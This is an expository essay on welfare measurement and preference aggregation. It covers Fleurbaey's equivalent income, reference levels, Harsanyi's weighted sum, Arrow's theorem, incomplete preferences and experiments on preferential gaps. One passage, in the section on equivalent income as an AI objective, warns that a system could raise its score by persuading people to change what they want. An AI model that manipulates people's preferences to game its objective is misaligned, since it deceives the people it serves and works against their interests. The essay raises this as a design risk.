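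Amartya Sen objected that two people in the same situation with the same preferences might still feel very different, one ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey's answer is to count moods among the attributes, since people have preferences about how much their moods matter compared with everything else. He would not use people's overall satisfaction with life as the measure, because it can contradict their preferences. For example, two people with the same preferences might agree that the first has the better life. If the first is disappointed after having had an even better life, and the second is pleased to be doing better than expected, ranking them by satisfaction would put the second ahead.

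Ann and Ben have different preferences, so the Same History Principle does not compare them directly. Equivalent income makes the comparison in three steps:

1. Ann is as well off as she would be with $24,000 and full health, because she is indifferent between the two situations.
2. Ben is as well off as he would be with about $24,589 and full health, for the same reason.
3. Of two people in full health, the one with the higher income is better off, whatever their preferences.

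It follows that Ben is better off than Ann. The first two steps rely only on Ann's and Ben's own preferences, but the third is an ethical premise that neither of them supplied.

### Better off with less

Ben counts as better off than Ann although he has $4,000 less and is no healthier. This violates dominance, the principle that having more of some good and less of none makes a person better off. Even if Ann's health rose to 0.81, giving her more of both goods than Ben, her equivalent income would be $24,300 and she would still count as worse off.

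We can't repair this by adjusting the formula. The contradiction in the previous section, where two people's rankings of health and money led in a circle, is an instance of a general theorem that Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proves about rankings of people's situations. It concerns two conditions:

- **Dominance.** If one person has more of every good than another, the first is better off, whatever their preferences.
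- **Respect for preferences.** Each person is better off with a bundle that they prefer, as the Deference Principle requires.

By the theorem, a transitive ranking can satisfy both conditions only if everyone it covers ranks all bundles the same way.

The proof builds the same kind of circle for any two people who disagree about even one pair of bundles, as long as their preferences have no sudden jumps.

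In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) prove an earlier theorem about distributions. If two people's preferences differ, no ranking of distributions can satisfy both an egalitarian transfer rule and the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if everyone prefers it. Under the transfer rule, moving goods from a person with more to a person with less never makes things worse, provided the giver has at least as much of every good as the recipient, both before and after the transfer. The 2006 version leaves out this rule, and so shows that the conflict already exists in the comparison of two lives.

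Sen hoped to avoid choosing weights by making only those comparisons that come out the same under every reasonable set of weights. With any positive weights, for instance, more of everything is better. But Brun and Tungodden (1998), in *The Indexing Impasse*, show that this approach also conflicts with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences.

Fleurbaey would resolve this conflict by weakening dominance, because he thinks people's preferences about their own lives deserve more respect than their views about who is better off than whom. Ann's case gives this some support, since she would give up $6,000 a year to be healthy and Ben would give up less than a quarter of that. But the verdict that Ben is better off is hard to accept without reservation, because he would gladly trade places with Ann. He would have $4,000 more and be no sicker. If a system paid for Ann's care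 first and explained that Ben was better off, he could reasonably reply that he would rather have her life.

Giving up respect for preferences would also have a serious drawback. A measure that always obeys dominance has to ignore preferences, so we would have to apply the same set of weights to Ann and Ben, which the method was supposed to avoid.

In the lecture slides *Well-being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey states that dominance can still hold without contradiction along a single path of bundles, each with more than the one before. For equivalent income, the path consists of every situation with full health, from the lowest income to the highest. Any measure that respects preferences and keeps dominance along such a path must compare people by finding the point on the path that each considers as good as their actual life. This is a good argument for the general method, but it doesn't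 determine which path to use.

### The reference level

The choice of path can reverse the ranking. Here are Ann's and Ben's equivalent incomes with different reference levels of health:

| Reference health | Ann | Ben | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $30,000 | $26,000 | Ann |
| 0.90 | $26,667 | $25,246 | Ann |
| 0.95 | $25,263 | $24,907 | Ann |
| 1.00 | $24,000 | $24,589 | Ben |

The ranking changes at a reference level of about 0.97, where Ann's and Ben's indifference curves cross. Their lives and preferences do not change between the rows.

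Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of reference ethical rather than empirical. The main argument for using full health as the reference, which Adler and Decancq attribute to Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert, is that nobody asks how much healthy people value their health before comparing their incomes. How much people value health starts to matter once some of them fall ill. Fleurbaey's more general test is that the reference should be one at which it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone.

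A higher reference level also lowers the ranking of people who care a lot about the good, because they would pay more to reach that level. As the reference rises from 0.8 to 1, Ann's equivalent income falls by $6,000 and Ben's by about $1,400. If policymakers give priority to the worst off, choosing full health as the reference favors sick people who care a lot about their health. Many would find that attractive, but choosing a reference level still means deciding whom to favor.

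For other goods the test gives less guidance. No level of leisure corresponds to full health, and people disagree about how much free time is ideal. Adler and Decancq mention that each person's own ideal could serve as the reference. Fleurbaey suggests a middle level as the reference for social status. He also considers a market in which meat is a cheaper source of protein than vegetables. If we think this is unfair to vegetarians, we could use reference prices at which the two diets cost the same. Committed vegetarians would then count as worse off than meat eaters with equal incomes.

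Critics have called the choice of reference arbitrary. Fleurbaey replies that principles of fairness can sometimes determine it. In one model of work and leisure, for example, the reference follows from requiring that leaving the market alone be among the best policies when everyone is equally productive. But he concedes that the literature is far from a complete theory, and people who reject a fairness principle have no reason to accept the reference derived from it.

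### Whose version of the preferences

The second ethical choice is how far to launder people's preferences before using them to calculate equivalent income. Suppose Ben has never thought about what his illness will prevent him from doing, and would care more about his health if he did.Only a small correction, raising his *a* from 0.25 to above about 0.36, would be needed for his equivalent income to drop below $24,000 and for him to count as worse off than Ann.

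Economists often recommend equivalent income over surveys of life satisfaction because people get used to hardship and report being content. Equivalent income only partly solves this problem. The man in the previous section who has had back pain for twenty years would pay little for relief, so his equivalent income is close to his actual income. A system that helped the worst off first would help him after someone with the same income and pain who had not yet given up on treatment.

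### When a preferential gap leaves a range

The equation requires a situation at the reference level that is exactly as good as the person's actual one. If the person's preferences have gaps, there may be no single income that makes the two situations equally good. Da Costa and colleagues note that equivalent income then becomes a range with an upper and a lower bound.

Ana, the worker with two job offers, values a healthy back at between $10,000 and $40,000 a year. Job M pays $70,000 but will give her back pain. If we take a healthy back as the reference and suppose that these limits apply at job M's salary, her equivalent income in that job is anywhere from $30,000 to $60,000. Job H pays $50,000 and leaves her healthy, so her equivalent income there is exactly $50,000. Neither Ana nor the measure ranks the two jobs, because $50,000 falls inside the range for job M.

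Similarly, one person is definitely better off than another only if the bottom of the first person's range is above the top of the second's. Decancq and Nys used this rule in their survey. Respondents first compared their own life with one in full health on half their spending, and each answer determined the spending level in the next question. They could also answer "I don't know". Four such questions gave upper and lower bounds on how much spending in full health would make a life as good as the respondent's own.

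With full health as the reference, the researchers could rank 51.1% of all pairs of respondents. About a fifth of pairs passed a much stricter test, under which one person counts as better off only if the comparison comes out the same way at every reference level. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the survey rather than from gaps in people's preferences, because a short series of questions can't locate even a sharp preference exactly. When the researchers ignored the last answer in each series, the share of pairs they could rank with full health as the reference fell to 46.3%.

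### Preferences over lotteries

Equivalent income uses only ordinal information about each person's preferences. A rival method also uses preferences between gambles. It started with the economist John Harsanyi, and Adler has developed it further.

The method relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions of rationality, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Fahrenheit. Adler adds two assumptions. In ranking gambles over the lives a person might lead, we should defer to that person's own preferences between gambles. And an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being is neither good nor bad. Together they imply that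 well-being is a rescaled utility:

$$w(x, R) = s_R \, u_R(x) + t_R, \qquad s_R > 0$$

Here *u* is the utility of bundle *x* for someone with preferences *R*, and *s* and *t* are scaling factors that may differ between people with different preferences. Someone has to choose these factors, and the choice can determine who counts as better off. In an example from Adler and Decancq, one set of preferences gives three bundles utilities of 1, 3 and 5, and another gives them 1, 5 and 4. If we multiply the first set of utilities by 50, a person with the first preferences is better off with every bundle. If we instead add 10 to the second set, a person with the second preferences is better off with every bundle. Adler proposes picking one very good bundle and one very bad one, and assuming that everyone with the good bundle is equally well off, as is everyone with the bad one. This assumption has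 the same function as the reference level in equivalent income, and it is just as much an ethical judgment.

The two methods can disagree even about people who make the same tradeoffs. Suppose Cara has the same income, health and indifference curves as Ann, but is more cautious about risk. Let the very good bundle be $40,000 with full health and the very bad one be no income. Ann is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 60% chance of the good bundle and a 40% chance of the bad one. Cara is indifferent when the chance of the good bundle is 77%. Their scores are then 0.6 and 0.77, so Cara counts as better off, even though both have an equivalent income of $24,000.

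Defenders of equivalent income find this odd. Once a life is over, there is no uncertainty about how it went, so they see no reason why attitudes to risk should affect how good it was. Adler answers that people constantly have to judge which risky choice is in their interest, and that a theory of well-being should help them do so. Suppose Ann and Cara can each keep their present life or take an even chance of an equivalent income of $10,000 or $40,000. Ann takes the gamble and Cara declines it. If equivalent income fully determined their well-being, both would face the same chances of the same levels of well-being. The gamble would then have to be good for both of them or for neither, so one of their preferences would be wrong. Whether this is a problem depends on whether people can be mistaken about which risks are good for them. Someone who defers to people's tradeoffs between health and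 money out of respect for their autonomy can't easily refuse to defer to their attitudes to risk.

It is unclear how much the disagreement between the two measures matters in practice. Adler and Decancq describe a comparison of about 20,000 Germans in which the two measures were closer to each other on who was worst off than either was to income, life satisfaction or an objective index. But a study of social progress in Russia between 1995 and 2005 found some substantial differences between the two.

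### Equivalent income as an objective for an AI system

If a system serves one person and knows what each option will lead to, it will make the same decisions with either method, because both scores rise whenever the person moves to a situation they prefer. The choice of reference level doesn't affect those decisions either. But equivalent income is measured in dollars, which makes it easier for the person to notice that the system has misjudged how much they care about their health.

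The two measures can lead to different choices under uncertainty. A system that maximized Cara's expected equivalent income would take the gamble for her even though she doesn't want it, because the gamble's expected value is $25,000 and her present life is worth $24,000. A score based on her preferences over lotteries would avoid that mistake, but the system would have to learn her attitude to risk as well as her tradeoffs. Adler and Decancq also mention a fix described by Fleurbaey, which is to calculate the guaranteed income in full health that the person finds as good as the gamble.

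With several people, the system also needs rules for combining their preferences, which again requires ethical choices. The designer must pick either a reference level or the scaling factors, and different picks could put either Ann or Ben first. This choice is narrower than declaring how much health is worth to everyone, but it can still determine who gets help. Designers should therefore make it openly and test whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable settings.

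Both methods, as Adler and Decancq present them, also assume that people's preferences stay the same for life, so neither prevents a system from raising its score by changing what people want. If a system persuaded Ann to care as little about her health as Ben does, her equivalent income would rise from $24,000 to about $28,400, with no change in her income or her illness. Scoring outcomes by her original preferences would remove this incentive, but the system would then keep using those preferences even after she had changed her mind for good reasons.

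## Combining the tradeoffs of many people

A system can use equivalent income to determine that Ann is worse off than Ben, but not how much Ben should give up so that Ann can gain. A town choosing between a clinic and a tax rebate has the same problem with thousands of residents, who disagree about how much money their health is worth. It needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking of the options. Such a rule can settle a conflict between people who each know what they want, but it needs a standard for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and people's preferences about their own lives don't provide one. If the residents themselves have no definite rate for trading health against money, combining their preferences won't produce one.

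### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose the town can afford one project. A clinic would improve health, a rebate would raise incomes, and extra public holidays would give people leisure. Three residents rank the goods as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | health | income | leisure |
| Karl | income | leisure | health |
| Lena | leisure | health | income |

Two of the three residents prefer health to income (Ines and Lena), two prefer income to leisure (Ines and Karl), and two prefer leisure to health (Karl and Lena). Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever project the town picks, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

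Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the rounds. If the first vote is between health and income, health wins and then loses to leisure. If the first vote is between income and leisure, income wins and then loses to health. Whoever sets the order, whether an official or a piece of software, can therefore choose the outcome.

This problem does not arise in some decisions. Suppose the town only has to decide what share of its budget goes to health, with the rest going to rebates, and each resident likes a share less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people always gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favorite at the top. Preferences over a single rate between two goods often have this form. With a third good, there may be no way to arrange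 the options on a line so that everyone's preferences have it.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule than majority voting exists. He set five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
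- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five. Majority voting fails the second. Borda counting, which also appears in the training of language models, fails the fifth. With four options, it gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the clinic first and the rebate second, and two others rank the rebate first and the clinic second. The rebate wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves the rebate to last place, it drops to 9 points and the clinic wins, although every voter still prefers the same one of the two.

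Weakening the second condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must still be transitive but its ties need not be, the only remaining rules are oligarchies, in which a fixed set of people decides whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference of the whole group.

The fifth condition, independence, is easier to give up. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) retells an example by David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under the first option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option. A rule that satisfies independence must rank the two options the same way it would if the four cared intensely and the fifth hardly at all. Nearly everyone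 would choose the cure, so a good rule must use more information than which option each child prefers.

A group's ranking can use extra information without measuring how strongly people feel. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker independence condition, under which the group's ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of those two. Indifference curves contain this information, so the condition allows the use of equivalent income. The drawback is that equivalent income requires choosing a reference level.

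Another possibility is to measure strength of preference, though Amartya Sen found that we would also need interpersonal comparisons. We might learn that Karl minds losing income for leisure twice as much as losing leisure for health, and still not know whether he minds either loss more than Ines does. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers whose systems share out scarce resources, lists the rules that each kind of comparison allows. It keeps versions of Arrow's third and fifth conditions, and adds that tiny changes in people's scores must not change the ranking abruptly.

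| What we can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing, though each person's own gains have sizes | One person decides |
| Who is worse off | Go by one position, usually the worst-off person's |
| The sizes of gains and losses | A weighted sum |
| Both | The average plus a term for inequality |

Designers in the first row have one solution. They can choose a benchmark, such as the town doing nothing, and rank the options by multiplying together everyone's gains over it. Measuring Karl's gains in a different unit would multiply every option's product by the same number, leaving the ranking unchanged. But this relaxes independence too, because the ranking depends on the benchmark.

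Combining people's grades still requires some comparison between people. If residents grade each project "excellent", "good" or "poor", ranking the projects by their median grade satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions, but only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau has shown that if their thresholds for each grade may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again.

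### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The most influential argument for adding up utilities comes from John Harsanyi, whose treatment of gambles is the main rival to equivalent income. His theorem of 1955 has three conditions, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out:

1. Each person ranks lotteries over the outcomes in the way expected utility theory requires.
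2. The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility theory.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If, in addition, someone finds it better, the group does too.

It follows that the group ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$V(x) = \sum_i a_i \, u_i(x), \qquad a_i > 0$$

The group is indifferent whenever everyone is, by the third condition, so its score for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two. The group's score must also be the average of its two scores, because the group follows expected utility theory too. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, preserves these averages. The third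 condition also lets us choose positive weights.

A driving score assigns weights to goods such as comfort and progress, while Harsanyi assigns them to people. Each person's own utility function determines the tradeoff between health and money, as a designer would want.

But Harsanyi "does not identify the weights", as Peitler and Schlag put it. His theorem doesn't determine them because the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Karl's utilities by ten, we must divide his weight by ten to keep the group's ranking the same. Giving everyone a weight of one is therefore meaningless until everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum.

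The weight given to each person also affects the rate of exchange between the goods. Ann would pay about $375 for an extra hundredth of a point of health, and Ben about $81. Suppose a program would give each of them that improvement for the same fee. If an extra dollar counts equally for each of them, the program is worthwhile at any fee below $228, the average of the two amounts. If a dollar for Ben counts three times as much as a dollar for Ann, the limit falls to about $155. So even with complete knowledge of both people's tradeoffs, someone must decide how to weigh Ann and Ben before we can say how much health is worth to the pair.

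Two other objections concern the sum itself. Peter Diamond doubted that a group should follow expected utility theory. If two patients need the same kidney equally, an equally weighted sum rates tossing a coin no better than giving the kidney to the first patient, although the toss seems fairer. Sen and John Weymark argued that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. Sen and Weymark's objection matters less for a system that aims to satisfy people's preferences than for one that aims at their well-being, but both still need the weights.

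### A clinic against a rebate

The choice of scale can decide the outcome. Suppose the town must choose between the clinic and the rebate. Rosa, who is poor, would gain from the clinic. Sam and Tess are richer and would do better with the rebate.

One way to make their utilities comparable is to take a longer list of projects and score each person's worst option 0 and their best 1. Suppose Rosa's score is then 0.6 higher with the clinic, while Sam's and Tess's are each 0.2 lower. Another way is to ask how much each person would pay to get the project they prefer. Rosa would pay $200, and Sam and Tess would pay $300 each.

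| | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Total for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-1 scale | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Willingness to pay | +$200 | −$300 | −$300 | −$400 |

The clinic has the higher total in points, and the rebate has the higher total in dollars. Both totals are weighted sums of the same scores. A tenth of a point corresponds to about $33 for Rosa and $150 for Sam, so adding up dollars is equivalent to adding up points with Rosa's score counted at two-ninths. The rebate wins whenever Rosa's score counts for less than two-thirds as much as Sam's or Tess's.

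Rosa's $200 doesn't show that she cares less, because it may be a month's food for her. As the model in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) makes explicit, willingness to pay rises with income as well as taste, and a planner who sees only the amount can't tell which is responsible.

Even if we measure preferences only by what people would give up, changing the unit can reverse the result. Suppose a day off is worth $40 to Rosa and $300 each to Sam and Tess. Rosa would then give up five days off for the clinic, and Sam and Tess would each give up one for the rebate, so the clinic wins by three days. Peitler and Schlag prove more generally that the results of a standard measure of consumer welfare can depend on which good serves as money.

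The usual argument for counting dollars is that the winners could compensate the losers. If Rosa would accept $200 in place of the clinic, Sam and Tess could pay her anything between $200 and $600, and all three would prefer that to the clinic. This is a good argument if they actually pay her, but otherwise Rosa loses the clinic without compensation.

Peitler and Schlag give a market example of the same reversal. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. The single price lowers the students' total surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, from $10,000 to $2,500. It raises the adults' surplus from $61,250 to $80,000, so the single price is better when surplus is counted in dollars. They then divide each group's surplus by what it would be if the good sold at cost. The students' score falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the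 adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices are better if there are equal numbers of students and adults. The single price is better again if students make up less than about 29% of the customers.

The 0-to-1 scale has some theoretical support. Peitler and Schlag strengthen Arrow's other conditions, require that the rule treat everyone alike, and relax independence in a particular way. They show that if there are enough possible options, only adding up scores on this scale meets these requirements. But the scale depends on which options it covers. If the town strikes every other project from the list and rescales, each resident's difference between the clinic and the rebate becomes a full point, and the rebate wins by two to one, even though nobody's opinion of either project has changed. Hall and colleagues object to this kind of scale because someone could manipulate a ranking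 by altering an option that has no chance of winning.

Peitler and Schlag's rule avoids the problem by scoring options against everything possible, whether or not it is on the current list. But someone still has to decide what counts as possible. If we decide that a full hospital is possible, and it doubles the distance between Rosa's best and worst options, her gain from the clinic falls to 0.3 and the rebate wins again. The scale also gives the same range to a person whose worst option is a dull holiday and a person whose worst option is death.

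Perhaps the public could also supply the weights given to different people. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimates from a survey in the United Kingdom how much extra weight people give to gains for those who are worse off. In its example, one policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3, and another moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9 at the same cost. With the median weights from the survey, 100 for the lower step and 50 for the higher, the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000. But respondents disagreed, and those in richer households were on average somewhat more averse to inequality. Taking the median is one way of combining their views, so the problem of aggregation remains, but now applies to people's views about the weights.

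No scale is neutral, but some are easier to defend than others. Adding up willingness to pay without compensation gives richer people more weight, and few people would propose wealth as a measure of how much someone's health matters. A designer who uses another scale at least has to state the weights and justify them.

### A hard choice as several weightings at once

Unlike everyone considered so far, Ana, who values a healthy back at somewhere between $10,000 and $40,000 a year, has incomplete preferences. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) offers a model that fits her case. Where several criteria matter and nothing fixes the exchange rates between them, a range of weightings is permissible, and each gives its own complete ranking. One option is better than another if it ranks higher on every permissible weighting. The two are equally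 good if they tie on every weighting, and the choice between them is hard if the weightings disagree.

Hájek and Rabinowicz mean weightings that it would not be a mistake to hold, so theirs is a model of value. We can use the same structure for a person's preferences by taking the weightings that the person accepts. Suppose someone puts a weight of between 0.4 and 0.6 on health and the rest on money. The person can have ten units of money, or some amount of health:

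| Units of health | Health's score at weight 0.4 | Health's score at weight 0.6 | Compared with ten units of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | gap |
| 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 | gap |
| 15 | 6.0 | 9.0 | tie at 0.4, health ahead at every other weight |
| 16 | 6.4 | 9.6 | health preferred |

The ten units of money score 6 when health has a weight of 0.4, and 4 when it has a weight of 0.6. Ten units of health score 4 and 6 on the same weightings, so the ranking depends on the weighting and there is a gap. Eleven units of health are better than ten on every weighting, but the gap stays open, as the small-improvement test requires. It closes only above fifteen units, where health scores higher than the money even at a weight of 0.4.

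The model also allows degrees, given by the share of weightings on which one option beats another. If we spread the weights evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, eleven units of health beat the money on about 62% of them, and fourteen units on about 92%. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when the share is close to 100%. Letting the majority of weightings decide can still produce a cycle. Suppose a person accepts just three weightings of health, income and leisure: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2; 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3; and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If each project provides one unit of one good, these weightings rank the projects exactly as Ines, Karl and Lena do, so majority rule gives the same cycle. Hájek and Rabinowicz make the comparison with Condorcet themselves, and describe a conflicted person as having a jury in their head.

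### When everyone has the same gap

In a hypothetical town, every resident accepts all the weights on health from 0.4 to 0.6. One project would give each resident ten units of health, and another would give each of them ten units of money. Under a unanimity rule, the town ranks one project above the other only if it scores higher on every weighting that any resident accepts. The town therefore can't rank these two projects, and neither can any of its residents. As with a single resident, the town would rank the health project higher only if it gave each person more than fifteen units of health.

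A planner who needs an answer could use a weight of 0.5. If the health project improves to eleven units, it wins by 5.5 to 5 with that weight, but would lose by 4.95 to 5.5 with a weight of 0.45. Every resident accepts both weights, so the planner's choice between them decides the result, as the analyst's choice did when they priced Ana's back at $25,000.

The ordinary Pareto principle permits this because it only requires the group to follow unanimous preferences, and here there are none. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain that under this principle alone, a planner may discard utility functions that everyone considers plausible. They add a second principle, that the group must not find one option at least as good as another if nobody in it does. In the town, no resident finds the health project at least as good as the money, because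 it scores lower at a weight of 0.4. Nor does any resident find the money at least as good as the health project, because the money scores lower at another weight. The group therefore can't rank either project first or call them equal. More generally, Kurata and Nakamura prove that the two principles together require the group to have the same set of utility functions as its members, if all members share one set and all the functions in it rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way.

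If residents have no preference between the projects, a planner can fairly defend picking one, since the town may have to build something and the choice overrides nobody. But that doesn't justify reporting that the residents' preferences favor the health project. Kurata and Nakamura's principle applies to the group's ranking, so a town can respect it and still choose a project by drawing lots.

Preferences can be aggregated even when people leave some pairs of options unranked. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for such incomplete preferences. In a finite population, if the group's ranking meets the paper's unanimity conditions, it can still be represented as a sum of representations of the individual rankings. The values in the sum may be impossible to compare,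 so the group's ranking can be incomplete too.

*Graph Aggregation* (2016) points out that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to incomplete rankings either. The unanimity rule satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. But if every ranking, including the group's, must have an option that is at least as good as all the others, only a dictatorship can satisfy those conditions. The unanimity rule avoids this result because it sometimes produces a ranking with no such option.

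### Indecision and disagreement

In a second town, every resident has complete preferences. Half put a weight of exactly 0.4 on health, and the other half put 0.6. The unanimity rule gives this town the same ranking as the first, so we couldn't tell the towns apart from the group's ranking alone. In both, neither ten units of health nor ten units of money ranks above the other, and it takes more than fifteen units of health to rank above ten of money.

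Aggregation can solve the second town's problem. Once somebody has fixed the scale and given the residents equal weight, their scores combine into a definite weight of 0.5 on health. Aggregation doesn't narrow the range in the first town, because each resident accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and any weighted average of those identical ranges is the same range. Wang makes a similar distinction, noting that hard choices can remain after we have dealt properly with moral disagreement and the aggregation of values.

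A decision would also affect residents of the two towns differently. In the second town, either project would disappoint half the residents, who could reasonably ask why their preferences counted for less. If the benefits can go to individuals separately, a system could avoid this by giving health to those who prefer it and money to the rest. In the first town, neither project would disappoint anyone, but letting residents choose individually between health and money would leave each of them with the same hard choice.

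A system therefore needs information about which kind of town it serves, and a vote may not provide it. If the ballot has no box for "neither", residents of the first town have to pick one of the options, and they may well split evenly, which would look exactly like the vote in the second town.

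## Experiments on whether people have settled tradeoffs

Ana and the two towns are made up, but the designers of a system that learns its rates from real people need to know whether and how often those people have preferential gaps. Ordinary votes and purchases hide these gaps, so experimenters have given participants ways to avoid choosing. Many participants use them, though how many depends heavily on the method.

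### Small improvements

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tried the small-improvement test on people they recruited online. They asked 99 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 42 answered that neither was better. When the researchers added two extra holidays to the lawyer's career, 33 of the 42 still said that neither was better. A separate group compared careers at two equally appealing law firms, and 85% of those who had been undecided judged one career better once the same bonus was added. The researchers found a similar but weaker contrast between a choice of seeing friends or doing sports and a choice of two gyms.

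To match Ana's pattern completely, people must also prefer the improved option to the original, as she prefers M+ to M. Only 20 of the 33 did. The questionnaire may be part of the reason. In a follow-up, Reuter and Messerli (2017, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*) had 151 people name two drinks, events or courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered a 5% discount on one. Sixty-four still had no preference, and only 26 of those preferred the discounted option to the same thing at full price. But when 103 new people answered only that last question, between 85% and 91% preferred the discount. People who have just answered "neither" apparently tend to repeat it, so the count of complete patterns is probably too low. But some of the earlier "neither" answers may also have come from inattention.

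Messerli and Reuter also asked 71 people who had no preference between law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would settle the choice. The average answer was about nine days, so the improvement needed was not tiny. People who cared more about holidays did not ask for fewer days. Messerli and Reuter count this as evidence against incomparability, arguing that if the careers could not be compared, people would be choosing the holidays for their own sake, and those who cared more about holidays would need fewer days. But people who can compare the careers should also need fewer days if they value each day more. The answers may also have been rough guesses, since participants had nothing to gain or lose by them.

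### An urn with unknown contents

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had 55 people in Maastricht, most of them students, make 21 choices for real money between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen color. Urn B had an unknown mix that stayed the same throughout. Participants knew the mix in Urn A, which went from 100 red balls to 100 black in steps of five. They could also pick a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns," which left the choice to a fair random device.

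Each change of five balls works like Ana's $500. Someone who treats Urn B as a 45% chance of winning is indifferent when Urn A also offers 45% and has a preference in every other row, so they should use the middle option at most once. Someone who can say only that Urn B's chance is between 33% and 47% can't rank the urns when Urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and may use the middle option three times. The researchers left out 20 people who made plainly bad choices, such as giving up a certain win. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the middle option more than once.

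Two further experiments tested other explanations. When a sure €7.50 replaced Urn B, 90% of participants used the middle option at most once, so mistakes near a tie are unlikely to explain the result. When the prize for Urn B rose to €20, participants used the middle option at higher winning chances in Urn A, as expected if they value Urn B at a range of chances.

People with complete preferences might also like to randomize, for example to hedge against an unlucky urn. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Again, about half of the participants showed the original pattern. Of these, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest in a way that fits both explanations. So only about a quarter of all participants showed behavior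 that points to incomplete preferences alone.

The two motives may also be connected. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* reports that the desire to randomize is widespread and not limited to choices between nearly equal options. *Difficult Decisions* describes a mechanism under which even very general models of complete preferences can explain only some patterns of choice. It finds that people whose choices these models can't explain also tend to randomize deliberately. So some people may toss a coin to deal with a gap in their preferences. Reuter and Messerli found that most people accept a coin toss in a hard choice, and do so about as readily as when the options are equally good.

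The gaps that Cettolin and Riedl found would close if participants knew what was in Urn B, since both urns paid the same prize in the original experiment. A system could close such gaps by supplying information. But Ana already knows both kinds of work well, and her gap is about how much pain matters compared with pay.

### Gaps that remain when people know the odds

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) looked for gaps of both kinds. Their main sample was 639 Americans, who compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they did not know how they ranked them.

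Paying people for not choosing is difficult because the payment can influence their answer. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and use them to choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason not to report preferences they did not have, much as people do when an assistant is learning what they want.

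In this sample, 39% of people reported a gap at least once in 50 comparisons, and those who did averaged 3.3 gaps each. Gaps made up only about 3% of all answers. The sample includes the original 119 people and 382 new people from a repeat of the experiment, which had matching results.

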